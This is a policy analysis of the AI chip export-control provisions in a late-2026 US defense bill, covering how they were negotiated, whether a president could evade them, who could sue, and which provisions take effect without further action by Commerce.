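| Servicing restricted chipmaking machines in China | Forbidden | Allowed with American permission |
| Renting chips abroad | Not covered by the AI OVERWATCH Act | License required for large-scale use |
| Volume of permitted chips sold to China | No fixed cap | Half of what the seller ships to American users |

Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so an outright ban on servicing would have gradually made the machines that Chinese factories already own less reliable. Under the softened version, a company such as ASML can ask the American government for permission to service them. The effect will therefore depend on how many requests officials approve, and a later administration could approve them all.

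This change matters a lot to ASML, which expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China. The Dutch government had objected to the MATCH Act on the company's behalf, and the American industry groups had opposed it in September. Pressure from them could plausibly explain the change, but no public account identifies who obtained it. Negotiators kept the threat to apply American controls to an ally's machines if the ally does not adopt its own controls.

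The six months cut from the Blackwell ban matter because of when Trump's term ends. If he signed the bill on December 20, 2026, his Commerce Department could change the performance threshold starting June 20, 2028, seven months before he leaves office. A two-year ban starting the same day would leave the department only one month to do so. The House committee's version was stricter because its two years began only when the administration sent Congress an AI strategy. If the strategy took more than a month, the ban would have outlasted Trump's presidency. Senators had accepted the shorter period by July, so the scandal neither caused this concession nor reversed it.

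Faisal described a 30-day notice period on December 4, but Busan Ilbo found a 15-day period in the text released four days later. Negotiators may have halved it in the last days, or Faisal's article may have relied on an older draft. The shorter period gives members less time to find out about a buyer and object.

Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, is the documented source of the chip rental language. His provision replaced the Remote Access Security Act. Negotiators also chose the cap on exports to China over the GAIN AI Act's rule about American orders. Accounts of the final text don't mention the earlier plan to cancel existing licenses for China. If negotiators dropped it, the licenses BIS has already approved remain valid.

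### Why the outcome differed from 2025

The bills' supporters had done much of the work before November. Unlike the GAIN AI Act, all three bills had been through a committee, House Foreign Affairs, by the end of April. Mast and Meeks, two of the four committee leaders whose consent the negotiators needed, had already taken part in votes on the bills. Warren, the third, backed all three. Scott, the fourth, did not signal his support until December 3, as Political Wire noted.

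The scandal best explains why Scott consented when he did, a month after the allegations emerged and just before he had to question Huang in public. It explains little about the contents of the measures, which were mostly in the bills by the summer. Scott never said publicly whether the allegations had changed his mind, and he might have agreed anyway.

Smuggling cases had strengthened the argument for the Chip Security Act since at least the Super Micro indictment in March, and the Megaspeed allegations and Huang's testimony strengthened it further. They give less support to the AI OVERWATCH Act, which mainly concerns sales that the government licenses, and almost none to the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking machines rather than chips. A member worried only about smuggling could have voted for the Chip Security Act's tracking requirement without supporting the other two bills.

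Public opinion favored limiting chip sales to China, but it is hard to show that this changed anything. The Ronald Reagan Institute published its 2026 national defense survey on December 3, the day Scott gave his approval. In it, 64 percent of respondents wanted chip trade policy to prioritize preventing a Chinese military advantage in AI, while 24 percent preferred to let American companies sell their technology abroad. A smaller majority, 57 percent to 36 percent, agreed that the government should strictly limit sales of the most advanced AI chips to China.

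Banks told an audience at the Reagan National Defense Forum that more than 60 percent of Americans opposed sending the best chips to China. That figure is higher than the survey's result for the question about sales and closer to its result for the broader question. The survey can reassure a member who already supports the controls, but it came out too late to explain the committee votes or the Senate package, and none of its questions were about the bills.

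The Business Times reports that the White House helped defeat the GAIN AI Act in 2025 but mentions no similar effort against the chip measures in 2026. One possible reason is that the Blackwell ban matched Trump's policy and the final text still let him sell H200s, while the GAIN AI Act could have delayed the H200 sales he was about to announce. Because the White House was quiet in public, Republican negotiators could keep the measures without openly defying the president. This was probably as important as the scandal, though White House officials may have won unreported concessions in private.

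The elections may also have helped. A Republican who wanted a moderate bill had reason to accept this one before Democrats took over the Senate in January and Warren could schedule a stricter one. Republican leaders also needed at least seven Democratic votes to end Senate debate on the defense bill, and many Democratic senators had objected to the war. The chip measures gave those senators something in the bill to support. No negotiator has described such a bargain, so this is an inference from the vote counts.

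### The bill's position on December 9, 2026

The text of the defense bill came out on the evening of December 8 and runs to more than 4,000 pages. In addition to defense policy, the House document has separate divisions covering the State Department, the intelligence agencies, water projects and forests. A president who vetoed the bill over chips would be rejecting all of these too. None of the division titles mentions the SAVE America Act, which suggests that the negotiators separated it from the defense bill.

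Because the text is a new bill, the July votes do not count toward its passage. It was due before the House Rules Committee on December 9 and would then go to both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Reuters reported that the House could vote that week, and The Business Times expected Congress to pass the new controls within days. As of December 9, neither chamber had held its final vote.

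Trump's position on the chip measures was still unclear. Neither Shepardson and Freifeld nor The Business Times mentions a statement of administration policy or a veto threat. In Lee's account, Trump said in the summer that he would sign nothing before the SAVE America Act and made no public exception for the defense bill.

The president could let the bill become law without signing it. To prevent a pocket veto in that case, Congress would have to deliver the bill by about December 22 and not adjourn before his ten days to act are up.

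## Whether a president must follow an export control statute

If the defense bill becomes law, its chip provisions will bind President Trump and the Commerce Department. The Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed" and gives Congress power over foreign commerce. But presidents have delayed, narrowed or ignored duties that Congress gave them, and courts have seldom made them comply. A statute is harder to evade if it works without any new action by officials.

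### Signing statements and delay

A president who dislikes one clause of a bill can sign the bill and publish a statement saying that the clause intrudes on his constitutional powers. The statement doesn't change the law, but he can use it to tell agencies how he wants them to treat the clause. In 2002 President George W. Bush objected this way to a clause letting Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" printed in their passports. The State Department refused to print it, and the Supreme Court sided with the executive branch in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in dissent that the Court had never before accepted a president's direct defiance of Congress in foreign affairs.

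That ruling would give Trump little support for ignoring a statute on chip exports. It rested on the power to recognize foreign governments, which the Court found belongs to the president alone, while the Constitution expressly gives Congress power over foreign commerce. He would have a somewhat better argument against any clause that set what he must negotiate with the Dutch or the Japanese, because presidents conduct diplomacy.

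Presidents delay more often than they openly refuse to comply. A 2017 law required sanctions on anyone who made a significant purchase from Russia's arms industry, but set no date for imposing them. Turkey began receiving Russian air defense missiles in July 2019. Trump waited until December 2020 to impose the sanctions, which included a ban on export licenses for Turkey's arms-buying agency. By then Congress had put a 30-day deadline for imposing them in that year's defense bill.

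### The order to control emerging technologies

Most of ECRA wrote existing practice into law, as Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* explained when the act was new. The law firm singled out section 1758, which ordered the executive branch to identify and control "emerging and foundational" technologies. Congress defined neither word and set no deadline. It did require public comment, and it told officials to consider whether foreigners were also developing the technology, whether controls would hurt American research, and whether they would work.

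BIS took public comments on emerging technologies until January 2019 but did not ask for comments on foundational ones until August 2020, two years after the law passed. In June 2021 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded that BIS had "failed to carry out its responsibilities", according to the law firm Torres Trade Law. The commission said Commerce had done nothing further after the two requests, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*.

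The criticism was too harsh on emerging technologies, since by its own count BIS had controlled 37 of them by October 2020, mostly by adopting decisions of the Wassenaar Arrangement. It was fair for foundational technologies. Torres Trade Law pointed out that BIS had identified none almost four years after ECRA became law.

BIS officials had reasons for going slowly. A control that allies don't share can push customers and research abroad, a risk the statute required officials to consider, and Wassenaar acts only when all its members agree. In 2022 BIS added that sorting technologies into the two categories was causing delay, so it decided to call them all "Section 1758 technology," expecting the departments to agree more quickly, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies*. The bureau now has a permanent office for the work,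 described on its page *Emerging Technology Division*.

When BIS restricted AI chips in October 2022, it used ECRA's general powers rather than section 1758. The bureau was therefore willing to act quickly on a technology it cared about, but Congress's order in section 1758 did not prompt it to act. Because that order had no deadline, nobody could identify a date on which BIS had broken the law.

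### Charging for licenses that are supposed to be free

ECRA forbids any fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering a license application. The Constitution also bars any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State." Yet in August 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. He said he had first asked for 20 percent. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected the money but had published no regulation requiring payment.

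Defenders of the arrangement argued that it was a voluntary bargain, not a compulsory tax, because a company that didn't like the terms could decline to sell. They could also argue that ECRA bars fees for applications, while the government would take a share of completed sales.

Critics answered that companies had no real choice, since they needed licenses and the government expected payment in return. The critics have the better argument. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge of 0.125 percent of a cargo's value, as applied to exports. The Court held that the charge was a tax, not a user fee as the government claimed, because it depended on the cargo's value rather than on how much the shipper used the harbor. A 15 percent share of revenue also depends on the value of what is sold, and the rate is 120 times as high.

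For the H200, officials used an arrangement with a firmer legal basis. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets presidents restrict imports that threaten national security. An H200 made in Taiwan enters the United States for its laboratory test, the importer pays the tariff, and the chip goes on to China. Customs officers, not BIS, collect the money, which is formally a tax on an import. In 1976 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld license fees on imported oil under the same law.

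Critics have a good reply, because the tariff fell mainly on chips that were about to leave the country. It covered chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, or between 20,800 and 21,100, if their memory speed also fell in a set range. Those ranges fit the H200 and AMD's MI325X, the two chips Trump had just cleared for China. The tariff exempted chips for American data centers and most other domestic uses. A BIS rule requires the chips bound for China to pass through the United States. Importers can normally reclaim most of a duty when they re-export the goods, so the plan raises money only if exporters can't get that refund. A court that looked past the name "user fee" in 1998 to what the charge did might do the same with this tariff.

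In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that if the president's power under IEEPA to "regulate" imports and exports included taxing them, the law would allow export taxes, which the Constitution forbids. The same reasoning makes it hard to read ECRA as authorizing charges on exports, but the ruling did not change section 232.

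No court is known to have ruled on either chip arrangement. The companies that pay could sue for refunds, as exporters did over the harbor charge. But Nvidia asked to make these sales, and a lawsuit would put its licenses at risk.

### The TikTok law

In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business by January 19, 2025. If it didn't, app stores and hosting companies would have to stop carrying the app or face penalties of $5,000 per user. TikTok had 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum penalty was $850 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline.

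Congress let the president extend the deadline only once, by up to 90 days, and only if he certified that a sale was well advanced and that binding agreements were in place. Trump never made that certification. On January 20, his first day in office, he ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. He renewed the order repeatedly, leaving the ban unenforced for a year, until a new ownership structure took effect in January 2026.

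Attorney General Pam Bondi also told companies such as Apple and Google in letters that they had broken no law, and gave up any claims against them. The letters said that shutting TikTok down abruptly would interfere with the president's duties over national security and foreign affairs. No court tested this reasoning, but if it were sufficient, a president could set aside almost any export control.

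The TikTok law relied on the attorney general to punish private companies, so it stopped working when she did nothing. That precedent is worrying for supporters of the chip bills, but the bills would work differently. Exporters already need a license to send a B200 to China, so if officials do nothing, the chip can't lawfully be shipped there. To get around the ban, someone at Commerce would have to sign a license that the statute would forbid.

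A president could also promise not to prosecute companies that export without a license. Exporters who relied on that promise would take a serious risk, because the government generally has five years to bring a case and a later administration could do so. Apple and Google accepted a similar risk when they restored TikTok to their app stores, though they waited several weeks until they had assurances.

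Weak enforcement can be much less visible. Chinese-owned companies may have been able to buy Blackwell chips outside China without a license for about 18 months before BIS issued guidance on such companies in May 2026, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Trump officials disputed whether the gap had existed. A failure to enforce a rule is hard to prove when officials can't agree on what the rule required.

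### Who could sue

To bring a federal case, a plaintiff must have standing. That means showing a concrete injury, caused by the conduct at issue, that a court could remedy. A citizen who simply wants the president to obey the law doesn't have it. Suppose BIS illegally licensed 10,000 B200s for Alibaba:

- **Nvidia** would have no injury, because it got the license it wanted.
- **AMD** would have a good claim if BIS had refused it a license for a comparable chip, because courts often let companies challenge unlawful favors to a competitor.
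- **An American cloud company** waiting for B200s would have to show that the sale to Alibaba delayed its own order.
- **An American AI developer** could say that the license strengthened a competitor, but would have trouble showing how much business it lost as a result.
- **A member of Congress** would probably fail. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court turned away six members who claimed that a law had weakened their votes.

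Courts haven't settled when the House or Senate as a whole can sue the executive branch. In 2020 an appeals court let the House challenge President Trump's spending on a border wall, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling after President Biden stopped the construction. A majority of the chamber would also have to be willing to sue.

Judges are especially reluctant to order the executive branch to enforce a law against somebody else. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court said that agencies normally get to decide when not to enforce a law, since they have limited staff and have to choose among cases. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), it held that two states had no standing to demand more immigration arrests, but added that the result might differ if officials completely abandoned their duties or handed out legal benefits. An export license is closer to a benefit than to a decision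 not to arrest someone, so a suit over an illegal license would have better prospects than one over the failure to enforce the TikTok law.

Even a plaintiff with standing would face ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act. The April version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, published by the U.S. Senate, would have put the new chip rules in the same part of ECRA as that exemption. A plaintiff would then have to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers, a kind of claim the Supreme Court described in 2025 as essentially a "Hail Mary pass". One of the few such claims that might succeed is a challenge to a license for a chip above a numerical limit, because a judge would only have to compare two numbers. A challenge to the honesty of Commerce's certification about a buyer would be nearly hopeless.

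Congress could have made lawsuits easier by removing the exemption for these provisions. Companies could then also have challenged license refusals, and most cases would probably have come from exporters seeking looser controls.

### What Congress can do without a court

Congress's strongest remaining tool is a spending bill that forbids BIS to use any funds to issue a particular kind of license. An official who knowingly violates such a limit commits a crime, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it may agree with the president.

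This happened on a small scale in 2011. Congress had barred the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China, but the office took part in talks with Chinese officials anyway, spending about $3,500. The Justice Department said the ban unconstitutionally restricted diplomacy, GAO concluded the office had broken the law, and nobody was prosecuted. Congress cut the office's budget by about a third the following year. But cutting BIS's budget would be a poor way to get stricter controls, because the bureau is already short of staff.

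Senators can also delay nominees. The under secretary who runs BIS and the assistant secretaries below him need Senate confirmation, and their nominations go through the Banking Committee. A hold by one senator has mattered less since 2025, when Republicans changed the Senate's procedures so that a majority can confirm many lower-ranking nominees in a single vote. A committee chair can obstruct a nominee more effectively by refusing to schedule a hearing. Elizabeth Warren could do that from January 2027, though an administration can often fill the job with an acting official for months.

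Hearings and subpoenas work better on companies than on officials. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that Jensen Huang was due to testify to the House Intelligence Committee behind closed doors on December 10, a week after his public appearance in the Senate. An official can claim executive privilege, and the Justice Department won't prosecute someone for contempt of Congress if the president told them not to answer. Congress can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, but that is slow. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not hear from him until June 2021.

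ECRA gives Congress a quicker way to get information about licenses. Mast didn't need a court or the administration's consent to publish the license figures in November 2026. An illegal Blackwell license would therefore be hard to keep secret, which is probably a better safeguard than the prospect of a lawsuit.

### Which chip provisions would work by themselves

The table assumes that the bill becomes law on December 20, 2026. It follows Busan Ilbo's account of the December text, except for the one-year deadline and the waiver for security mechanisms, which come from Bill Huizenga's June version.

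| Provision | What has to happen first | What Commerce can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the most powerful chips | Nothing; officials must refuse applications | Whether to change the threshold, from June 20, 2028 |
| 15 days' notice of other licenses | Nothing; it applies to each proposed approval | How much evidence to send Congress |
| Cap of 50 percent on sales to China and Macau | Little; BIS already has a similar rule | How to count sales to American users |
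| License for large-scale chip rental | Commerce issues a rule | Which rentals to approve |
| Security mechanisms on exported chips | Commerce issues a rule, within a year | Which mechanisms to accept, and whether to use a waiver |
| Controls on chipmaking machines | Commerce issues a rule by May 19, 2027 | Which requests to service machines to approve |
| Action on fake account networks | Commerce decides by July 18, 2027 | Whether to list anyone at all |

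The ban on the most powerful chips is the hardest provision to evade. The April version tied the measurement of TPP to BIS's formula as of January 1, 2026, so officials couldn't have exempted a chip by changing the formula. It also prohibited general licenses, which permit a whole class of exports at once, and contained no presidential waiver. Its weakest point was an exception for chips "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". A company could have sold a powerful chip as a workstation product, and Commerce would have decided whether to accept that description.

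The requirement for security mechanisms leaves much more to officials. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Laiba Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, quotes the committee's version from March. It required mechanisms that could reliably detect diversion only "to the maximum extent practicable" and listed "periodic" inspections as one of the options. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating items off-site first. Under that wording, Commerce could require surprise inspections or accept ones scheduled once a year.

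The rules on chipmaking machines are the most exposed to delay, because Chinese factories can keep buying whatever current rules allow until Commerce issues the new ones. The deadline makes a breach easier to identify than it is under section 1758, but no account of the text mentions a penalty for missing it. The House committee's version of the AI OVERWATCH Act handled delay better. It made Commerce refuse licenses until the administration delivered its AI strategy, so delay would have blocked exports instead of allowing them to continue.

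A narrow reading could weaken the rental provision. BIS might argue that its November 2026 rule already does most of what the text requires, although that rule covers shipments of chips and not their rental.
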